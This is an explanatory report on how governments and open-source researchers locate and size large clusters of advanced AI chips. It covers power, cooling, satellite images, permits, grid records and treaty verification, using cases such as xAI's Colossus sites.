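# Locating and Tracking Large Clusters of Advanced AI Chips

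## Why AI chips are tracked, and who tracks them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying and adding very large blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the best-known example; Google designs its own, the TPU. Companies use these chips, also called accelerators, to train AI models and then to run them for users. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its training data well, and a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train. Governments therefore want to know who bought the chips, whether they are still where the buyer installed them, and whether anyone has quietly gathered a large number in one place. A cluster of about 100,000 state-of-the-art chips is a good test case because it is large enough to train a serious model and to leave traces.

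### Why the chips sit together

One chip cannot hold a leading model or process its training data in a useful time, so developers split the work among many chips. Each chip computes its share, then must exchange results with other chips before the next step can begin. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that Meta wrote for its Llama 4 models, which can synchronize more than 100,000 GPUs. Communication between GPUs slows with distance. A message to another rack in the same zone of the building takes 7 times as long as a message within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta uses several buildings because a cluster this size often does not fit in one, but it keeps them near each other and connects them with a dense mesh of links.

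A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run, whereas a site is a physical location. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, treats buildings as one data center when they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The buildings may not share a network, and the owner may divide them among many users and jobs, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Unless an operator links several sites, a cluster can be no larger than the site that holds it, but it may be smaller.

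### 100,000 chips and 100,000 H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much that a simple count is of little use, so analysts convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to that of an H100 (about 2 × 10¹⁵). For instance, the 58,300 Nvidia B300 chips at Meta's site in Aiken come to 147,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, about 112,000 Huawei-designed chips come to only 81,000 H100e. The ratios in the table follow from estimates of this kind.

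| Chip | H100e per chip | 100,000 chips in H100e | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | about 250,000 | about 40,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | about 230,000 | about 43,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B, as mixed at Horinger | 0.72 | about 72,000 | about 139,000 |

100,000 current Nvidia chips have about two and a half times as much computing power as 100,000 H100e. Confusing the two can easily cause large errors, and so can misidentifying the chips. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Wuhu had 97,000 H100e. Five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000, even though its figure for the site's electrical power had hardly changed and its chip count had risen from about 101,000 to about 173,000. The estimate fell because Epoch AI now believed the site held far fewer of Huawei's 910C chips than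 it had thought, along with 83,600 of the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

Even with the right chip, H100e measures specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. The calculation leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, though a training run depends on both.

### How the largest sites have grown

According to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the world's leading data centers each had 100,000 H100e in mid-2024. Colossus 1, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), reached that size in September 2024 and had doubled by February 2025. By Epoch AI's account, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, then became the largest, with 300,000 H100e in June 2025. The lead changed several more times before Meta's Prometheus took it in May 2026, with about 760,000 H100e.

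Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, another SpaceXAI project in Memphis, as the largest site at the end of November 2026, with 1.475 million H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 1.019 million, New Carlisle 818,000, Prometheus 770,000 and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta 769,000. The capacity of the largest site grew nearly fifteenfold in the 27 months from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, doubling about every seven months on average.

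A cluster of 100,000 H100e would now be about 7% of Colossus 2. A single entry in Epoch AI's log, for 31 October 2026, adds more than 200,000 H100e at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses. Outside the United States, a cluster of 100,000 H100e is still large. Horinger is a little smaller, and the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories" are each to host at least that many, according to the think tank interface. A cluster of 100,000 B300s is equivalent to 250,000 H100e, which would have made it larger than any site in the world until June 2025.

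### Compute security and the comparison with uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the goal of tracking "compute security", which means knowing reliably where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from getting them to rogue actors. They want states to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Under their proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale and move. Enforcement officers would visit data centers to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal so that it could not return to the market unnoticed. The chips could also report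 their own location.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for tracking chips rather than data or algorithms. Computing power is detectable, because training needs buildings that draw a great deal of electricity; excludable, because governments can stop a sale; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. Hendrycks and colleagues add that computing power predicts what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark scores. This correlation is a good reason to watch chips, but it doesn't show how many are dangerous, and that number falls as developers find more efficient methods.

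The comparison with uranium is strongest for chip production. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step for AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Like uranium enrichment, chip production is difficult and concentrated, and the chips are physical objects that officials can count and seize.

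*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because data passes through it and the chip remains. A data center then corresponds to an enrichment plant. This matters for tracking because a diverted chip can work on one model after another for as long as it lasts, whereas uranium that goes into a weapon is gone.

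The comparison with nuclear material weakens once the chips have left the factory. Border checks and international inspections use the radiation from uranium and plutonium to detect them. Chips emit no radiation, and Sastry and colleagues say this makes them harder to detect at ports. Possessing AI chips is also not suspicious in itself, because they run chatbots and office software for ordinary customers, whereas very few people have an innocent use for highly enriched uranium. Manufacturers also ship chips in bulk. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

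AI chips also age much faster than plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. A chip lasts several years, and newer models outclass it sooner than that. This helps monitors somewhat, because a chip they lost track of in 2023 matters less every year. But it also means that a register of chips needs constant updating. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips shipped in the last two years, so a register that was complete two years ago and not updated since would miss most of it.

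Chips have one advantage over uranium for tracking, because the engineers who design them can build in ways to verify their location.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, found that researchers compare AI with nuclear technology for several purposes that do not require the two to be alike. This seems to justify using the comparison as a source of ideas, such as how to seal a camera. It does not support a plan that requires chips to be as easy to detect as plutonium.

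### How sure a tracker has to be

Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states. They think great powers can deter each other, in the last resort by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. Terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can obtain. Even partial success is useful, and Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that their on-chip measures would reduce the expected number of working chips that smugglers deliver. But a small group might do harm with far fewer than 100,000 chips, and small numbers are the hardest to trace. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that rivals could share the aim of keeping chips from terrorists. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, and after the Soviet collapse it started a programme to help contain unsecured stocks there. It might encourage China to safeguard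 its chips for the same reason.

Enforcing export controls requires evidence about specific buyers, shipments and addresses. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Ansari observes that such rules depend on abilities they do not provide. Officials would have to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it is shipped on through a third country, and prevent a barred customer from renting the same computing power over the internet.

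Someone who wants to know a rival's total capacity can tolerate a good deal of error. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two, but even if Horinger had double its estimated 81,000 H100e, it would still be far behind Colossus 2. It is unclear whether governments have estimates even this precise. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, expresses only the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

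Verifying a treaty is the most demanding of these tasks because an inspector has to establish that no undeclared cluster above the agreed limit exists. The difficulty depends on the limit. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Anthony Aguirre's would prohibit systems above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e counting 8-bit operations. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above 16 H100s. An inspectorate that could find only clusters of 100,000 chips or more would have to detect clusters thousands of times smaller to verify Scher's limit. Ansari argues that even treaty verification should not wait for tamper-proof hardware, because hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, works in roughly this way.

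### Who does the tracking

Exporting governments see licence applications and customs declarations, and they can question the sellers, which are often companies subject to their own laws. But their officials usually need the host country's permission to enter a data center abroad.

Rival intelligence services can track chips without anyone's permission, using satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging tool, would be enough to let a rival spy on AI projects at most companies.

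Treaty inspectors would have whatever access a treaty gave them, but no such treaty exists yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access would greatly affect which methods inspectors could use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can use satellites on its own, but that aircraft need access to the airspace and monitoring electricity consumption needs the utility's cooperation.

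Open-source researchers do surprisingly well without special access, working from commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings and customs records. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its database's coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites; by late November the database had 99 sites. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, and most of those it covers are in the United States, where owners announce them and file for permits. The 44% figure is therefore evidence of how much a small team can find when owners aren't hiding their sites, but it is little evidence of how much the team could find if a state were hiding them.

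### Three parts of the work

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under someone's control. They therefore divide the work into three parts: tracking new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, finding existing chips that are hidden, and monitoring known chips to prevent forbidden use.

The search for hidden chips depends on how well new chips are tracked. If the tracking works, the search only has to cover chips that already existed when the agreement began, and those are ageing. But if new chips keep escaping the tracking, they add to the hidden stock and the search has to continue indefinitely.

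These tasks also differ in difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips and watching known ones would remain feasible even if much smaller numbers of chips mattered, because inspectors can deal with those chips individually. Finding hidden chips becomes harder as the number falls, since a small facility looks like any other building. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images make undeclared data centers easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten disagree. They accept that concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but do not think anyone can rule it out.

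Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, which deal mostly with monitoring chips that inspectors have already found. They do not conclude that all the effort should move to finding chips, where progress may be harder. They assess only technical feasibility, and acknowledge that law, commerce or national sovereignty may block a scheme that is technically feasible.

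## What 100,000 chips need, and how to estimate a site's size from outside

How hard it would be to hide 100,000 chips depends largely on the power, cooling and staff they need. Anyone can calculate most of this from published specifications. Researchers do the calculation in reverse when they cannot enter a data center, using its cooling equipment to estimate how many chips it holds.

### Power for 100,000 H100s

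An H100 draws up to 700 watts (W), so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts (MW). *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds 575 W per chip for the ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies in the servers, bringing the total to 127.5 MW. Storage, switches and other equipment add about 10%, which raises it to 140 MW. The analysis rounds this up to about 150 MW, five times what the US government's El Capitan supercomputer needs.

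All of this is IT power. The site also uses power for cooling and lighting, and loses some when converting electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* accounts for this overhead with a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the maximum power of the whole site divided by its maximum IT power. It assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A cluster with 140 MW of IT power therefore needs a supply of 168 to 196 MW.

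Some estimates allow 1 kW per H100 and others 1.5 kW, a difference of 50 MW for this cluster. The gap is mostly the difference between average consumption and capacity. The higher figure is Patel and Nishball's IT capacity, the most that the equipment might draw at once, rounded up from 1.4 kW. A capacity of 1 kW would be too low, since the chip and its server alone can draw 1.275 kW, but 1 kW is a reasonable average. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be 0.84 to 1.12 kW per H100.

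The right figure is 1.4 or 1.5 kW for someone looking at substations and cooling equipment, and about 1 kW for someone looking at a year's electricity use. A cluster that trains models all year would average more than that. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* puts utilization at over 80% for AI training, compared with 50–60% for ordinary cloud computing. Patel and Nishball's estimate of annual consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours at a cost of $124 million, equals a constant 181 MW. That is close to the site's full capacity, so the estimate is better treated as an upper limit.

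### Cooling, substations, floor area and cost

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which the site must release outdoors. It can use air-cooled chillers, refrigeration units that look from above like long boxes with rows of small fans. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that 121 chillers at that site could support 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. At that rate, 140 MW would take about 85 chillers. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that those at one Google building support about 30 MW each, so five might be enough for 140 MW.

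The electricity usually arrives through a substation, but even a large one may not supply enough power. In May 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 was getting 150 MW from the local grid, less than the 168 MW that 100,000 H100s need even at the lower PUE. The site had twice that many chips by then, and xAI made up the difference with gas turbines.

Floor area is harder to estimate. Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with an area of 100,000 square metres. At the same density, 140 MW would cover about 20 football pitches. One of the Colossus 2 buildings, a former warehouse, has about 810,000 square feet (75,000 square metres), according to the energy-data firm Cleanview. But SemiAnalysis points out that space costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment. Operators therefore have little reason to economise on space, so a building's area is poor evidence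 of how many chips are inside.

The network limits how far apart the chips can be. Copper cables work up to about 3 metres, and the cheaper kind of optical link works up to about 50 metres. Patel and Nishball report that links reaching 500 metres to 2 km can cost 2.5 times as much, and that those reaching further cost at least ten times as much. In 2024 they knew of no single building with room for a new 150 MW deployment.

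Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 million per megawatt of IT power: $26 million for servers and networking and $12 million for land, buildings and utilities. For 140 MW this comes to $5.3 billion, of which $3.6 billion is for servers and networking. Patel and Nishball put the servers alone at over $4 billion. The cost of the buildings is less certain. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that, according to a draft of the filing, the company built its first two Colossus 2 clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure can hardly include the chips. A monitor tracking construction spending could therefore see much less than the benchmark predicts, but the servers would still cost billions.

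### Keeping the cluster running

Hardware in a cluster this large fails often. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) draws on the most detailed public record of such failures, from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would have about one every half hour.

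Patel and Nishball estimate a similar figure from network link failures. If each chip's link lasts five years on average before it fails, the first failure among 100,000 links would come after about 26 minutes. The close agreement is partly luck, because Meta counted failures of every kind, while Patel and Nishball counted only link failures.

Operators keep spare servers switched on so that training can continue when a server fails. Restarting the failed server often fixes it, but sometimes a technician has to replace a part, or unplug an optical connector and clean it. Patel and Nishball say repairs take at least several hours and sometimes days. The computer maker Lenovo recommends that buyers of its B300 racks who want next-day service keep spares on site equal to 2% of their order. A cluster of 100,000 B300s has 25,000 trays of four chips, so it would need about 500 spare trays.

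These figures imply technicians on site and regular deliveries of parts, though none of them gives a headcount. Teague and colleagues consider this hands-on work the biggest obstacle to running such a cluster under the sea. On land, signs of this work are weaker evidence of a cluster, since a warehouse also has parked cars and delivery trucks.

### The same sum with newer chips

Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, comes in racks of 72. Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by December 2026, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (Park, 2026). At that rate, 100,000 Rubins are about six weeks' output.

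Nvidia rates the rack at up to 227 kW, or 3.15 kW per chip. For the previous chip, the B300, Lenovo rates a rack of 72 at 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW. The table adds Epoch AI's standard 14% for other IT equipment to both racks' ratings. It applies the same cost per megawatt to all three chips, as Epoch AI does, because AI chips' price per watt has hardly changed.

| Chip | IT power per chip | 100,000 chips | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e | IT power and cost of 100,000 H100e |
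|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 140 MW, $5.3 billion | 100,000 | 140 MW, $5.3 billion |
| B300 | 2.1 kW | 214 MW, $8.1 billion | about 40,000 | 85 MW, $3.2 billion |
| Rubin | 3.6 kW | 359 MW, $13.7 billion | about 11,300 | 41 MW, $1.5 billion |

A cluster of 100,000 chips gets larger and easier to see with each chip generation. With Rubins, it would need about two and a half times as much power as with H100s and would have about 880,000 H100e. At the end of November 2026, only two of the sites that Epoch AI tracks had more H100e.

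A cluster of 100,000 H100e has become smaller, now fitting in about 157 Rubin racks and needing less than a third of the power it needed in 2024. Park reports that Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell data centers in containers that each hold seven racks, so 23 containers would hold the whole cluster. Nvidia says that installation on a prepared site could take as little as 14 days instead of about six months.

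The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can occupy existing buildings and may lack distinctive equipment. A cluster of 100,000 H100e was well above that range in 2024 but can now fall below it. If a treaty set its limit in H100e, compliance would become harder to check by satellite with each new chip model, even if nobody tried to hide anything.

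The power could be as low as 28 MW for 100,000 H100e. Nvidia also advertises a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins, which is 2.5 kW per chip including cooling, and the 28 MW figure assumes the same rate. The design depends on software that caps each chip's power and moves unused power to chips that need it. Nvidia illustrates it with inference, which means running finished models for users, and acknowledges that training leaves less power to spare, so 41 MW is the safer estimate for a training cluster.

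### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment because it is outdoors and its size depends on the heat it has to remove. Analysts first identify the type of cooling, then count the units and the fans on each. Counting fans takes an image in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers into a cooling capacity. Two more steps lead to the chips:

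IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

The estimate includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and other equipment, as in the table above.

The second step requires knowing the type of chip. Sometimes the owner has announced it. Otherwise Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner had bought by the time the site opened, allowing about three months between sale and installation. For example, a Microsoft site that began operating in the second quarter of 2025 would have Nvidia B200s. This reasoning could become circular, because some of Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership come from its studies of data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only estimates that don't rely on those studies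 here.

The specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it could compare against another figure, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4.

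These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit the reference cases, and the largest errors were bigger before that adjustment. The sites with good reference figures are also ones whose owners or regulators publish a lot. A factor of 1.4 seems reasonable for a well-documented American site, but a factor of two is safer for a site known only from images.

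Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

Even an accurate figure for cooling capacity may be a poor guide to how much power the computers use. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implies. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building there at only 79 MW. An analyst who assumed the towers were working at full capacity would have overestimated the IT power by a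 factor of more than two.

Other evidence can catch such mistakes. American data centers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit application lists the number and power of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, though at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and some from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

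### One estimate with its error

Colossus 2 is a good test of estimating a site's size from its chillers, because the owner later published the real numbers. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. If all of this is IT power and each of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs 2.2 kW, the site had room for about 92,000 chips, or 232,000 H100e.

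| Assumed error | IT power | GB200 chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 MW | 92,000 | 232,000 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 143–280 MW | 66,000–129,000 | 166,000–325,000 |
| Factor of 2 | 100–400 MW | 46,000–184,000 | 116,000–464,000 |

An analyst could be fairly confident that the site had capacity for 100,000 H100e, because even the lowest figure is above that. But the analyst could not tell from these chillers alone whether the site had 100,000 chips.

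SpaceX, which now owns the site, stated in its stock market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". The estimate of 92,000 was about 16% too low. SpaceX must have meant 110,000 GPUs, although "GB200" can also mean a unit with two GPUs. With 220,000 GPUs, 210 MW would provide less than 1 kW for each, about half of what a GPU and its share of the server need. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers and puts the IT power at 239 MW.

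All these figures assume that the analyst knows which chip the site uses. With 200 MW of IT power, a site would have about 143,000 H100e if it used H100s, 236,000 if it used B300s and 490,000 if it used Rubins. The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, a range nearly as wide as that from a twofold error in estimating the cooling. Dates help narrow the range, since nobody could have filled a building with Rubins in September 2025. Knowing the owner also helps, unless the owner bought the chips secretly.

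### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 comes closest to a documented case of the 100,000-chip cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in late April 2024, and by 2 September the site had 100,000 H100e and 139 MW of IT power, at an estimated cost of $5.3 billion. These figures closely match the budget above, but they are not independent of it, because Epoch AI uses much the same assumptions about power and cost. The speed matters more for monitoring, because the conversion took just over four months and someone who bought one image every six months could have missed all of it.

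By July 2025 the site had doubled and xAI had added another 30,000 B200s, bringing it to 276,000 H100e. In September, Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some of the chillers and was installing large cooling towers, so it cut its estimate to 209,000 H100e. It raised the estimate again in November, when it expected a third substation to be supplying the building. Chips may have been idle in the meantime, but a change of cooling equipment can also make capacity seem to fall when all the chips are still there.

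The Federation of American Scientists used Colossus 1 to test what an analyst can identify from images. Memphis's utility had published the capacity of two of the site's three substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's plans confirmed this. Size is only a rough guide, since the substation labelled 150 MW was supplying 142 MW.

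In another case from the report, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. The county approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and 12 were visible in October. Turbines stand in the open, so local campaigners could count them. They also knew how many to expect because the permits were public, though few countries publish as much.

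The Federation cites Epoch AI's estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site's total power. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to fit many other figures. The report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report carefully applies the same method but gives little independent confirmation of it.

### When images contradict announcements

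The Federation's other case is the Khazna data center at Ajman, which has 20 halls of 5 MW each. If the full 100 MW is IT power, the site could hold about 47,000 B300s, or 118,000 H100e. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before, with a resolution of only ten metres, supports this.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, images from May and June show builders still laying the floor, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna's schedule also slipped. The company had promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

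3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt when the site had about 350 MW of cooling, by Epoch AI's estimate from a satellite image. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Musk's claim was more premature than baseless, as was Khazna's.

In both cases the owner claimed too much, as companies that want customers and investors tend to do. Analysts can readily detect this from images, because a building without a roof or enough cooling cannot be running at full capacity. A state that wanted to evade a limit would claim too little, which is harder to disprove. The analyst would then have to show that a building contains chips when only equipment that could cool them is visible.

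### What the outside view cannot settle

According to the Federation, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation agrees that images cannot show the chips, but thinks they are good enough for rough estimates of capacity. The record since then supports the Federation on power. Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips, because the type of chip nearly always comes from another source, such as a company's filing or an estimate of its purchases. Images taken before the roof goes on can sometimes show how many rows of racks the builders have planned, but not what will go in them.

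Nvidia says its power-management software lets operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same site power. An analyst who knew a site's chip model and exact power might therefore still undercount the chips without knowing how the operator ran them.

Overhead images also don't show whether the buildings at a site form one cluster. Two buildings a few hundred metres apart could be training one model together or serving two unrelated customers. Even if they share a network, it may be too slow for some kinds of training. In an earlier Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the network between the eight groups of chips was seven times slower than the network within each group.

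Images reveal even less about what the chips are doing. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a cluster of over 220,000 GPUs that xAI had built for itself. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started by 1 June, but it found no major change since February in an image from 15 June, apart from some solar panels. It knew that one of the world's largest clusters had probably changed users only because Anthropic had announced the deal. Electricity readings might help distinguish training from other work, because training keeps chips busier than ordinary cloud computing. But running a popular chatbot can keep them busy too, and the readings belong to the utility and the operator.

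## Searching for large AI data centers

Most owners of large AI data centers don't hide them, but they aren't required to report them to a monitor, so analysts have to find them. Text is easy to search, so analysts usually start with news and permits and buy detailed images once they know roughly where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods of detecting unauthorized data centers by the access they need. National technical means, such as satellites, need little or no access to the suspected country, while other methods need its approval.

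### News and permits

Epoch AI hears of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. It learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their similarity to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching for one site can also reveal others, as when the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park.

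News reports can reveal a large data center years before it opens. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg has described a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The site might start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, though DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Projects of this size also involve many people. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in one industrial zone, or about 1,400 per project. If nobody is trying to keep them quiet, some of those people will probably mention the work online or to a reporter.

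Permits usually give more precise information than news reports. An application for an air quality permit can include the address, the owner and blueprints, often before construction begins. But the owner listed may be an unfamiliar holding company. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that companies often operate through holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. American power projects are listed in queues that anyone can download, but there is no such queue for data centers.

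The results of a permit search depend on local law. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local rules differ, so some construction records never become public. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that dozens of data centers in Texas, including OpenAI's Stargate, built large power plants with little or no public notice. They first obtained a minor air permit, which does not require the environmental review and local consultation needed for a major permit.

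China is harder to search this way. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with US regulators, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

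Searches of news and permits also turn up ordinary data centers, which need backup generators too. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in China in 2023. Most of them probably did ordinary computing, so an analyst who finds a data center there must still determine whether it contains AI chips.

### Grid requests and electricity records

Developers have to request grid power well before opening a site that needs 100 MW or more. Epoch AI uses these requests where grid operators publish them. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported its new loads in 2024, and many of them were large data centers. A request gives a rough location and the planned power, but plans change, and a factory might need just as much power.

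Once a data center is running, its electricity use can help identify it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe looking in utility records for a high load that stays nearly constant day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cold-storage warehouses also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of specialised computers that earn digital currency.

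Crypto mines are the most troublesome of these because they also resemble data centers in other ways. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, about what 40,000 H100s need with their cooling, and the largest reach 500 MW. A utility that searched its records for steady loads above 10 MW would find many AI sites, but it could not tell from the load alone which sites were used for AI.

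These records belong to the utility, so they are most useful to a government checking its own territory or an inspectorate with treaty rights. They are also becoming less complete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that state regulators had approved off-grid data center projects with enough generating capacity to power New York City several times over. Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and Chevron were among the companies developing such sites. Epoch AI expects nearly all data centers with their own power plants to connect to the grid eventually, but until then a search of utility records would miss them. Gas turbines are visible from above, however, so these sites may be easier to recognize in overhead images.

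### Optical images

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images with a resolution of ten metres. These show cleared land and new buildings but not what the buildings are for. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst needs a resolution of at least 50 cm to identify a data center's equipment. Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, so a private group has to narrow the search first. Recent images are harder to obtain than old ones, and cloudy regions can go a long time without a usable image.

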